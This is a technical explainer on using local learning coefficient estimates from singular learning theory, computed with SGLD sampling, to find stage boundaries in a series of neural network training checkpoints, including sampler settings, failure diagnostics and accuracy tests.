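# Using local learning coefficient estimates to find stage boundaries in a series of training checkpoints

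## What the local learning coefficient measures and why it might mark stages

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent. At each step, a program measures the error, called the loss, on a batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The checkpoints from one run make up a checkpoint series.

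Most tools for looking inside a single checkpoint work on activations, the values that flow through the network on a particular input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they encode some property in a readable form. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of stopping a language model at the end of "The keys on the table" and checking whether a linear function of the activations predicts that the subject is plural. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property, such as the text being in French. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. In transformers, the usual architecture for language models, they also study attention heads, the components that move information between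 positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

This work is laborious to repeat for every checkpoint, and a probe requires knowing in advance which property to test for. Anyone with a long series therefore needs a way to choose which checkpoints to examine. The loss curve is an unreliable guide because it can stay smooth while the internal structure changes. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explained why in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A large model learns many things at once. While one structure forms in one part of the network, another part may be memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling and never flattens. His group had found four or five stages in the training of a language model with three million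 weights, mostly invisible in the loss. When the interviewer objected that they were a little visible, Murfet agreed, but thought that identifying them from the loss curve alone would have felt like reading tea leaves.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be plotted alongside the loss as a second curve. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

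### Counting the nearby weights with low loss

Degeneracy is the extent to which one can vary the weights near a point without changing the loss. The loss that matters here is the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, as opposed to the training loss on a finite set of examples. Take a point w\* that is a local minimum of the population loss L, and draw a ball around it small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does V(ε), and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the number λ in

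V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and m, the local multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1 the logarithm disappears and the volume follows a plain power law. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, hence that the minimum is more degenerate. (Checkpoints are seldom exact minima, which is one source of trouble for the estimates.)

If the loss for a single weight w is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and the contribution is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss can range over the same interval whatever ε is, so it contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, the low-loss region is roughly a box with these sides. Its volume scales as the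 product of their lengths, so the LLC is the sum of the exponents.

A model with d weights has an LLC of d/2 at an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, and no minimum has a higher one. Murfet gave AXRP the example of a loss in ten variables. The coefficient is 5 where the loss looks locally like a sum of ten squares, and 4 where it looks like a sum of only eight, which leaves two weights free. In cases like these, the LLC is half the number of weights the solution uses. This simple count no longer works when the loss is quartic or more complicated in some directions.

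*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists exact values for several small loss functions. The last column below follows from the power law.

| Loss near the minimum | Number of weights | LLC | Share of V left when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3 | 3/2 | 0.1% |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 3 | 1 | 1% |
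| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 3 | 1 | 1% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/2 | 10% |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 32% |

Cutting the tolerance a hundredfold cuts the volume of the low-loss region a hundredfold if the LLC is 1, but leaves almost a third of it if the LLC is 1/4. Lau and colleagues describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to locate that region after halving an already small tolerance, which is one bit in the first case and a quarter of a bit in the second.

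The second and third rows have the same LLC but quite different shapes. In one, a weight has no effect on the loss, while in the other all three weights affect it, two of them only weakly. Equal coefficients at two checkpoints therefore do not prove that the networks work in the same way. The bottom row is a product, so the rule of adding exponents does not apply. Either factor can make the loss small by itself, so the volume shrinks at the slower of the two factors' rates, which is the quartic one.

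The logarithmic factor can noticeably change an estimate of λ. Levine works through the loss a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero along both axes, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The exact area of the low-loss region is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), or about 1.32 at ε = 0.01 and 0.224 at ε = 0.0001. Fitting a plain power law to those two areas gives an exponent of about 0.39 instead of 0.5. The two values differ because λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, while any measurement is made at a finite scale.

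### Why the LLC is not curvature

The LLC measures how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance ε is reduced. It does not measure curvature, so Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a wide, flat valley. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the valley a hundred times more sharply curved and the low-loss interval ten times shorter at every tolerance. But a hundredfold cut in ε still shortens that interval by a factor of ten, as before. The added curvature changes the constant c and leaves the exponent the same.

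The converse case is more serious for anyone who measures flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the origin, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁² · w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of all zeros, yet their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an explanatory article on LLC estimation, points out that computing a valley's volume from the Hessian gives infinity for trained networks, because they typically have many directions in which the second derivative is zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the zeros, which makes the volume finite but still leaves out the higher-order terms that determine its true value.

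Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the point. Curvature lacks this invariance, since rewriting a model in rescaled weights can change its Hessian without changing what the model does.

### How the best trade-off changes with the amount of data

The LLC describes the loss surface at one point. The reason to expect it to mark stages comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and updates it on n examples to get the posterior. If L_n(w) is the average loss on those examples, the posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density at w times exp(−n · L_n(w)).

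How much posterior probability collects around a given minimum w\*? Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, since the exponential has crushed them. What remains is a region of volume roughly V(1/n), which is n^(−λ) up to constants and logarithms, multiplied by exp(−n · L_n(w\*)). The negative logarithm of the total is the local free energy, and taking it gives Watanabe's formula:

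F_n ≈ n · L_n(w\*) + λ(w\*) · log n

Most of the posterior lies around the minimum with the lowest free energy. The first term of the free energy penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, the number of examples. The second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of n. A less accurate but more degenerate solution can therefore have the lower free energy when n is small, but once n is large enough, the more accurate solution has the lower free energy.

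Suppose minimum B has a loss 0.01 lower than minimum A and an LLC higher by 5. At n = 1,000, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 relative to A's, but its higher LLC adds 5 · log 1,000, or about 34.5. A's free energy is therefore lower by 24.5. Because free energy is on a logarithmic scale, the odds favor A by tens of billions to one. At n = 10,000, B's lower loss subtracts 100 and its higher LLC adds 46, so B is strongly favored. The two free energies are equal where 0.01n = 5 log n, at about n = 4,170. The odds go from ten to one for A to ten to one for B between roughly 3,900 and 4,430 examples, a narrow range compared with those on either side.

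Those figures leave out the formula's lower-order terms, which include a constant for each neighbourhood's prior probability. If that constant favoured A by 5 units, the switch would move to about 4,730. With large enough constants, some switches would never occur. Murfet told AXRP that nobody knows the lower-order terms for real networks, so one could not tell from the formula alone whether such jumps happen, even in small networks.

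In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough that they could derive the coefficients exactly. It compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them, and the columns of its trained weight matrix form the corners of regular polygons. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The LLC rises by 1.5 because the sixth corner fixes three parameters that were free before, two coordinates and a bias, each adding one half. A variant of the pentagon also has an LLC of 8.5 but a loss of 0.06180, so the formula's two main terms favor the hexagon over it at every sample size n. When the team sampled from the posterior at different sample sizes, they observed the main switch that the formula predicts.

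Hoogland and colleagues call a sequence of such switches the singular learning process. In its standard form, each switch lowers the loss and raises the LLC. (Their paper at one point describes the sequence as running between "increasingly degenerate neighborhoods", but in the case it illustrates the LLC rises, so the neighborhoods become less degenerate.) Between switches, the posterior stays around one minimum and the LLC holds steady, so a plot of the LLC against n would look like a staircase. This is the reasoning behind using plateaus in the LLC curve of a training run as stage boundaries.

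### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

This picture describes Bayesian learning, but a checkpoint series comes from gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines Bayesian learning as the change in the posterior as the number of samples n increases. Gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights step by step, and a run that goes repeatedly over a fixed dataset never changes n. The posterior can also shift its mass to a distant region without passing through the weights in between, whereas gradient descent has to follow a path there. Levine states the problem as follows: "Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian; gradient descent is not". Murfet told AXRP that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent currently has no rigorous justification.

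The best evidence for taking it anyway again comes from the six-input network. When Chen and colleagues trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual form that uses small random batches of data, the same polygons appeared. Each sudden drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern they named opposing staircases. They proposed that every such transition in training has a Bayesian transition behind it, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It is a conjecture, and it looks most convincing in this network, which has only 18 weights.

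Other theoretical work approaches the gap from the side of the dynamics. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, study Langevin diffusion, an idealized gradient descent in continuous time with uniform random noise. They consider two separate regions of zero loss with a barrier between them, and ask how long the noise takes on average to carry the weights from one to the other. At a low noise level T, a barrier of height h and d weights, the logarithm of the mean time is

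h/T + (λ − d/2) · log T

plus smaller terms, where λ belongs to the starting region. Since log T is negative, a lower coefficient means a longer stay. At T = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the mean stay by a hundred if everything else is equal. The LLC thus has a consequence for motion as well as for posterior probability, at least in this setting. Applying the formula to real training would require control over noise that varies from place to place, and a proof that the diffusion remains a good approximation over the very long times involved. It also compares two regions of equal loss, while the staircase is about solutions of falling loss.

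Some observed stages do not fit the staircase. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input, and over two successive stages the estimated LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1, while the test loss dropped by only 0.07 and 0.05. The formula permits such a stage, because free energy falls if λ decreases while the loss stays constant, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theoretical account as an open problem. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes a candidate mechanism, in which noise pulls the weights from less singular to more singular parts of the zero-loss set, with a force that becomes extreme close to the most singular parts. No one has shown that this happened in the regression transformer.

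*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by treating each point on the training path as the centre of its own local Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the weights close to that point. An LLC estimate then describes the loss surface around one checkpoint, based on samples of nearby weights, and requires no assumption about why training arrived there. Treating a plateau in the LLC curve as a stage boundary does require an assumption about training, namely that the plateau is a pause between two changes in the network, as it would be for the posterior. Hoogland and colleagues adopted the rule by analogy with the posterior, and expected larger networks to change more gradually than the toy model, with only brief pauses between changes.

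## Estimating the coefficient at each checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume of low-loss weights directly in a network with millions of them. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights close to a checkpoint and record how much worse than the checkpoint they are on average. If w\* stands for the checkpoint's weights and L_n for the average loss on n examples, the LLC estimate is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w\*)]

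The samples come from a localized posterior, with density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²)

The inverse temperature nβ sets how heavily the density penalizes loss, and the localization strength γ sets how heavily it penalizes distance from the checkpoint. Since n and β occur only as a product, one can treat nβ as a single number.

We can estimate a volume exponent from an average loss. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is exactly c · ε^λ, then the volume with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβ · ε), so the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. This argument ignores the pull of γ and assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum and that the power law still holds at losses as high as the sampler reaches. Real checkpoints violate all of these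 assumptions to some degree.

### The update rule

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small random batches and adds Gaussian noise to each. One run of it, started from the checkpoint, is a chain. Published versions of the update differ in their signs and in their factors of γ, so it is safest to derive it from the posterior. The negative logarithm of the density above has the gradient nβ · ∇L_n(w) + γ · (w − w\*). Langevin sampling moves against half of this gradient, scaled by a step size η, and adds noise with variance η to every weight:

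Δw = −(η/2) · [nβ · ∇L_m(w) + γ · (w − w\*)] + N(0, η)

Here L_m is the loss on a batch of m examples. (Most papers write the step size as ε, but this report uses ε for the loss tolerance.) The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second moves them back towards the checkpoint.

The update in Lau and colleagues' paper agrees with this one. Its first term has a plus sign because they take the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss. In the appendix of Hoogland and colleagues' paper, both terms have the wrong sign, so a literal implementation would increase the loss and move away from the checkpoint. The pull there also uses half of γ. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, leave the factor of one half out of the posterior but give a pull that assumes it. These look like slips of notation,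 but the inconsistent factors of one half mean that a γ copied from a paper can be wrong by a factor of two in someone else's code.

A toy loss settles which convention a program follows. Take d weights that each contribute (h/2) · w² to the loss, so that h is the curvature. With exact gradients and a small step, the estimate should come to

(d/2) · nβh / (nβh + γ)

If h equals γ/nβ, correct code returns d/4. Code that halves the pull returns d/3, and code that doubles it returns d/6.

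Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights, and the steepest direction limits it for the rest. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The common choice borrows from the optimizer RMSProp, which keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient g:

v ← α · v + (1 − α) · g²

A = 1 / (√v + δ)

Δw = −(η/2) · A · [nβ · ∇L_m(w) + γ · (w − w\*)] + N(0, η · A)

The decay rate α controls how quickly old gradients drop out of the average, and the small constant δ prevents division by zero. A weight with large gradients takes smaller steps. The noise variance must be multiplied by the same factor A, or the chain will sample from a different distribution. Strictly, the update also needs a correction term because A changes as the weights move, but this version omits it.

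Furman and Lau give the general form for any preconditioning matrix A. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used RMSProp preconditioning on checkpoints of public Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They say one of the main limitations of their work is that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings.

### Choosing the settings

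The table lists published settings for three transformers, the first two from Hoogland and colleagues. The third comes from *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, whose network learned lattice patterns with a connected path from bottom to top. That paper used its sampler to measure how averages over the localized posterior respond to changes in the data, not to estimate LLCs, but the sampler had to sample from the same kind of distribution.

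| Setting | Two-layer language model | Regression transformer | Lattice transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 3 million | about 50,000 | about 15 million |
| Sampler | SGLD | SGLD | RMSProp-preconditioned |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 | 10,240 |
| Burn-in steps | none listed | 1,000 | 9,728 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
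| γ | 100 | 13.3 | 0.5 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 | 50 |

The step size in the last column is not comparable with the other two, because the preconditioner rescales it for each weight. With the listed δ of 0.001, the step for a weight whose gradients are close to zero is a thousand times larger than η. The decay rate was 0.99.

The first choice is which data to compute the loss on. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set aside a million lines of the text collection used for training. For the regression transformer, they generated a fixed set of about a million examples. The size of the set made little difference to the estimates once it passed a threshold. It matters more to compute the checkpoint's own loss and the sampled losses on the same data. If the loss is 0.01 higher on one dataset than on the other, the estimate shifts by 0.2 at nβ = 21.7, and by far more at the high values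 of nβ recommended on theoretical grounds.

The theory also requires the loss to be a log-likelihood of independent examples, whereas a transformer's training loss averages over overlapping stretches of the same text or sequence. Hoogland and colleagues compared coefficient estimates from the two kinds of loss on the regression transformer. Both put the checkpoints in the same order, and only the final checkpoint's estimate differed noticeably.

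Both they and Lau and colleagues save time by reusing the batch losses that the sampler has already computed for its gradients, instead of evaluating the full dataset at each step. Batch size had a negligible effect on the regression estimates over the range they tried. Chains are independent runs of the sampler from the same starting point with different noise. Averaging over more chains reduces the random error, and the spread between chains gives a first indication of how large that error is.

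A chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero, and the excess loss then rises to its typical level. Including the samples from this rise lowers the estimate, so researchers usually discard them as burn-in. In experiments on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain.

The chain length needed depends on the step size and on γ. In a direction that does not affect the loss, only the pull towards the checkpoint limits how far the weights drift, and the effect of the starting point fades over roughly 2/(ηγ) steps. That is 20 steps at the language-model settings and about 500 at the regression settings, so both sets of chains run for about ten times as long as this. On a quadratic loss, leaving out the burn-in at the language-model settings would lower the estimate by at most 5%. Chains can take longer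 to explore real loss surfaces.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't move far enough in the steps it has, and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate or makes it diverge. On a quadratic loss, the chain diverges once nβ times the curvature, plus γ, exceeds 4/η. With the language-model settings, this limit is a curvature of about 180. Larger models tend to need smaller steps, and therefore longer chains.

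To check the step size, Lau and colleagues suggest computing an acceptance probability on one step in twenty. An exact version of the sampler uses this probability to reject some steps and so correct numerical error, but here it serves only as a warning. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average falls below that range, the remedy is a smaller step. They recommend a larger one in their appendix, which must be a mistake, since they also explain there that low acceptance indicates high numerical error.

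The localization strength γ controls how far the sampler moves from the checkpoint. In a flat direction, a weight typically moves 1/√γ from its starting value, which is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 0.27 at γ = 13.3. A strong pull also lowers the estimate. In the toy formula above, a quadratic direction contributes its full 1/2 only if nβ times its curvature is much larger than γ. At the language-model settings, a direction with a curvature of 4.6 contributes half of what it should. The estimate therefore depends on curvature even though the LLC does not. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that still prevents chains from escaping to better solutions.

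The last choice is nβ. Watanabe's theory supports β = 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, that makes nβ about 72,400. Because nβ multiplies the gradient, a value this high requires a small step size to keep the chain stable. Noise from the random batches then starts to dominate the injected noise, so one needs larger batches and longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues therefore sample at a higher temperature, using the rule nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size. For a batch of 100, the rule gives 21.7, which matches the value they list. For a batch of 1,024, it gives 147.7, but they list 66.7, so anyone repeating the regression experiment should use 66.7.

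### From sampled losses to an estimate

The following numbers are invented. A checkpoint has a loss of 3.50, and four chains run at nβ = 21.7. After burn-in, their average losses are 5.31, 5.42, 5.36 and 5.47. The mean is 5.39, which exceeds the checkpoint's loss by 1.89, so the estimate is 21.7 × 1.89, or about 41.0. The individual chains give estimates of 39.3, 41.7, 40.4 and 42.7, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.8.

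Dividing any published estimate by nβ is a useful check, because it gives the average rise in loss among the sampled weights. Here that rise is 1.89, which is very large for a language model: the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token falls by a factor of more than six. A chain at this temperature samples a wide region around the checkpoint, far from the limit of vanishing loss tolerance in which the theory defines the LLC.

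The same division shows where a change in the curve comes from. Between two checkpoints, the estimate changes by nβ times the change in the average sampled loss, minus nβ times the change in the checkpoint's own loss. Hoogland and colleagues report how the estimate and the test loss changed over each stage of the regression run. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Training steps | Change in LLC estimate | Change in test loss | Change in estimate ÷ 66.7 | Implied change in average sampled loss |
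|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | +21.4 | −0.32 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | +149 | −2.21 | +2.23 | +0.02 |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −12.3 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −44.1 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | +3.56 | −0.029 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Over the first 40,000 steps the average sampled loss hardly moved. The sampler ended up at about the same loss whether it started from the untrained network or from one that had learned the task, and nearly all of the rise in the estimate simply mirrors the fall in the loss. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps the position reverses. The test loss was almost constant, while weights near the checkpoint became much better on average, and this is where the LLC curve contains information that the loss curve lacks. (The test set and the sampler's data are different draws from one source, so differences of a few hundredths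 mean little.)

In the language model, the estimate rose by 8.62 between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Dividing that rise by 21.7 gives 0.40, which equals the drop in test loss over the same steps. In the first 900 steps, the estimate rose by 26.4, or 1.22 after the same division, while the loss fell by 2.33, so the loss at the sampled weights fell too. An analyst who sees the LLC rise as the loss falls should subtract the divided rise from the drop in loss before concluding that the two curves are independent evidence of a change.

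### Reading the traces

An average over chains can conceal a failed run. Hoogland and colleagues therefore plot the running estimate of every chain against the number of steps, with the average across chains laid on top. After τ steps, the running estimate is

λ̂_τ = [(τ − 1) · λ̂_(τ−1) + nβ · (L(w_τ) − L(w\*))] / τ

A program can update the running average at each step without storing the chain. In a healthy run, the traces rise from zero and level off. The running average reacts slowly because it includes early values, so it is useful to plot the raw batch losses as well.

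Divergence is the easiest failure to recognise because the trace shoots upwards, sometimes until it overflows. It happens when the step is too large for the steepest direction, and reducing the step size or nβ can fix it. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to explore the same region. Lowering nβ makes the estimate depend on larger rises in loss, which takes it further from the coefficient's definition. Mild cases are more dangerous because the trace shows no obvious problem. On a quadratic loss, if the step size is half the stability limit for a direction, that direction contributes twice what it should to the estimate.

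If a trace is still climbing when the chain ends, the sampler has not converged, and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift in the raw loss can indicate a serious underestimate. Longer chains fix this, but computing time grows in proportion to their length. A larger step size also works and takes less computing time, but it makes the chain more likely to diverge.

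In an escape, the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. Its trace bends downwards, and if it stays there long enough, the estimate becomes negative, although a true LLC is never negative. A positive estimate does not rule out an escape, because averaging can hide one chain's losses below the checkpoint's among others above it. One should therefore look for the downward bend in individual chains.

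Negative estimates also arise when the checkpoint is not a minimum, which is the normal situation during training. If the loss has a slope of size g at the checkpoint and no curvature along that slope, the sampler slides downhill until the pull of γ stops it. This adds

−(nβ)² · g² / γ

to the estimate. At the language-model settings, a slope of 1 subtracts 4.7. At the regression settings, the same slope would subtract about 335, so even a slope of 0.1 costs 3.3. Slopes are usually steeper early in training, and early checkpoints are therefore prone to this error.

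Doubling γ halves this term, and a higher γ also keeps chains from escaping, but it makes the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the surface. As γ becomes very large, the toy formula tends to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so the estimate becomes a rescaled measure of curvature, which the LLC was meant to improve on. A smaller step size or a shorter chain can also prevent an escape, but the chain may then explore too little.

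Published advice on γ varies. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping it between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, while reducing the step size and lengthening the chain. They base this mostly on deep linear networks, where they could start from a known minimum. Hoogland and colleagues, who had to measure checkpoints in the middle of training, used 100 for their two-layer language model and 300 for a one-layer version. They found stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough, but consider it an open question why the method works away from minima. They raise the possibility that the sampler is measuring the LLC of a different function, for which the current weights are in equilibrium.

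### One setting for the whole series

The estimate depends on γ, nβ, the step size and the chain length, so changing any of them partway through a series can produce a jump unrelated to the network. For example, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 10 at nβ = 21.7 contributes 0.34 to the estimate at γ = 100 and 0.41 at γ = 50. Halving γ between two checkpoints would therefore raise its contribution by 19% with no change in the weights. The true LLC is unknown for most networks, and Lau and colleagues compare estimates for these networks only with others made under the same conditions.

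Settings that work at the end of training may fail at the beginning. Hoogland and colleagues chose settings with a grid search on final checkpoints, then tested them on some earlier ones, where the chains were less stable and could diverge. For a new series, good checkpoints to test are the first, the last and one from the steepest part of the loss curve. If the settings fail at any of these, the whole series needs new settings, including the checkpoints where the old ones seemed to work.

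Using the same γ at every checkpoint can bias the estimates by different amounts, because the curvature and slope change during training and a fixed γ then suppresses a different share of the loss surface at each checkpoint. Repeating part of the series at a second value of γ shows whether a turn in the curve still appears, and takes much less compute than repeating all of it.

### Why a smooth curve is not a precise one

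Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before estimating the coefficient at each checkpoint. With the batch size held constant, every checkpoint then receives the same injected noise and the same sequence of batches. This makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, though the difference was barely visible for most of training. Resetting the seed helps with finding boundaries because the slope of the curve depends on differences between neighbouring estimates, and subtracting one estimate from the other cancels any error they share.

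The estimates still contain the shared error. A different seed could shift a long stretch of the curve up or down and leave it just as smooth, so the scatter of points around a fitted line underestimates the uncertainty. Repeating the series with several seeds gives a better measure. When Hoogland and colleagues did this for the regression transformer, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.2 on average over training. The rise of 149 between steps 1,000 and 40,000 is much larger than that, but the final rise of 3.56 is smaller. Shared error partly cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, so 4.2 is not the exact error on the final rise. Finding that error would require computing the rise separately for each seed and comparing the results.

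### Computing cost

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step on a batch of the same size. The language-model settings require 20 × 200 = 4,000 steps per checkpoint, so a dozen or so checkpoints take as many steps as the 50,000-step training run. The regression settings require 50,000 steps per checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take as many steps as the 500,000-step training run. Saving checkpoints at logarithmic intervals limits the total, because the number of checkpoints then grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. The sampler also has to keep a second copy of the weights in memory to calculate the pull towards the checkpoint.

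Hoogland and colleagues report that estimating the coefficient across all checkpoints took about 200 hours on a single A100 GPU for the two-layer language model and about 125 hours for the one-layer model. They used fewer chains for additional runs of the two-layer model, which took only about 2 hours each on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. The hardware also differed, so the smaller number of chains may not explain the whole reduction. The regression transformer took up to 72 CPU hours per run. The chains are independent, so a cluster can run them all at once.

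The code for these experiments is public. Anyone who uses it, or a newer library, should first read the update step in the current version to check whether the temperature setting means β or nβ, whether the step size is the variance of the noise or its standard deviation, and what multiple of γ scales the pull toward the checkpoint's weights.

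## How accurate the estimates are

LLC estimates can be accurate in value, order or shape. An estimate is accurate in value if it matches the true coefficient. Two estimates can be in the right order even if their values are wrong. A curve of estimates has the right shape if it rises, falls and levels off at the same training steps as the true coefficient, and finding stage boundaries depends on this.

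The curve of estimates can have the right shape even if the values are wrong. If every estimate were a third of the true coefficient, the plateaus would still be in the right places. The same is true whenever the estimate depends only on the true coefficient and increases with it, although a gentle slope could look flatter or steeper. An error that changes during training for some other reason, such as a change in curvature, does more harm because it can add a turn to the curve or hide one.

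### Deep linear networks

Checking values requires networks whose exact coefficient someone can calculate. No such calculation exists for deep nonlinear networks, so researchers use deep linear ones. A single matrix could do the job of all their weight matrices, but many different sets of matrices give the same product, which makes the loss surface highly degenerate. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among all the weights that reproduce a given target matrix. If there are N layers of width d and the target has rank r (the number of independent directions in its output), her formula reduces to

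λ ≈ r·d − r²/2 + (N + 1)/(4N) · (d − r)²

plus a rounding term of at most N/16. Ten layers of width 100 contain 100,000 weights, so an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum would have an LLC of 50,000. For a target of rank 50, the formula gives 4,437.5. A method that merely counted weights would be wrong by a factor of eleven.

Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and reduced about half of the matrices to a random rank. Each network produced its own training data, so its weights were a global minimum, and the sampler started from there. The estimates followed the formula closely across all six classes, and also did so when the sampler started from weights that gradient descent had found in 50,000 steps. They report the size of the errors only in plots. Lau and colleagues report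 the same test, but Furman and Lau both co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent replication.

One weakness of the test is that Furman and Lau tuned the step size once per size class, and some chains diverged. They list 93 networks at 10 million weights and 54 at 100 million, compared with 99 or 100 in the smaller classes, though limits on computing time also affected those counts. The other weakness is that the formula gives the lowest coefficient among equivalent solutions, while the weights under test may have a higher one. In the ten-layer example, suppose that one matrix has rank 50 and the other nine are invertible. Changing that matrix alone can alter all 10,000 entries of the product independently, so the LLC at that point is 5,000, and a perfect estimate would look 13% too high compared with the formula.

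Even a perfect sampler would not return the exact coefficient from a finite dataset. Lau and colleagues' expansion of the quantity that the estimator targets contains a random term that depends on which examples the dataset includes. Converted to the scale of the LLC, this term is on the order of √(λ/(2 log n)). For an LLC of 40 and a million examples, that is about 1.2, or 3%. Halving it would require raising n to the fourth power, so more data is not a practical remedy.

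Furman and Lau also checked whether using random batches distorts the estimates. On a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of twenty units, they compared SGLD with an older algorithm that uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some steps to correct numerical error. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Random batches are therefore an unlikely source of error on this network, but both methods could still be wrong because nobody knows its true coefficient.

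In another experiment, they divided one layer's weights by a factor and multiplied the next layer's by the same factor, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The estimate stayed constant, within its statistical error, as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they set the preconditioner by hand based on the factor they had chosen, whereas in a real network the sampler has to learn suitable step sizes from the gradients.

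### A benchmark for samplers

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed the ambiguity about the true value by using solutions whose exact coefficients can be calculated. For networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, they set the weights to the most degenerate solutions, where Aoyagi's formula is exact. For networks of up to about 10,000 weights, they also constructed less degenerate solutions and found the exact coefficients by solving a series of integer optimization problems, which become infeasible for larger networks.

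They tested five samplers on 100 networks each, running one chain of 50,000 steps per network and discarding the first 90%. The samplers were plain SGLD, two adaptive versions of SGLD that set a step size for each weight (one using RMSProp preconditioning, the other based on the Adam optimizer), and SGHMC and SGNHT, which add momentum.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. The adaptive samplers stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. At the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, many of its chains diverged. An analyst who does not know the true coefficient would be unlikely to choose those step sizes. The adaptive samplers' advantage was less clear for networks with 100,000 weights than for larger ones, and it was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million.

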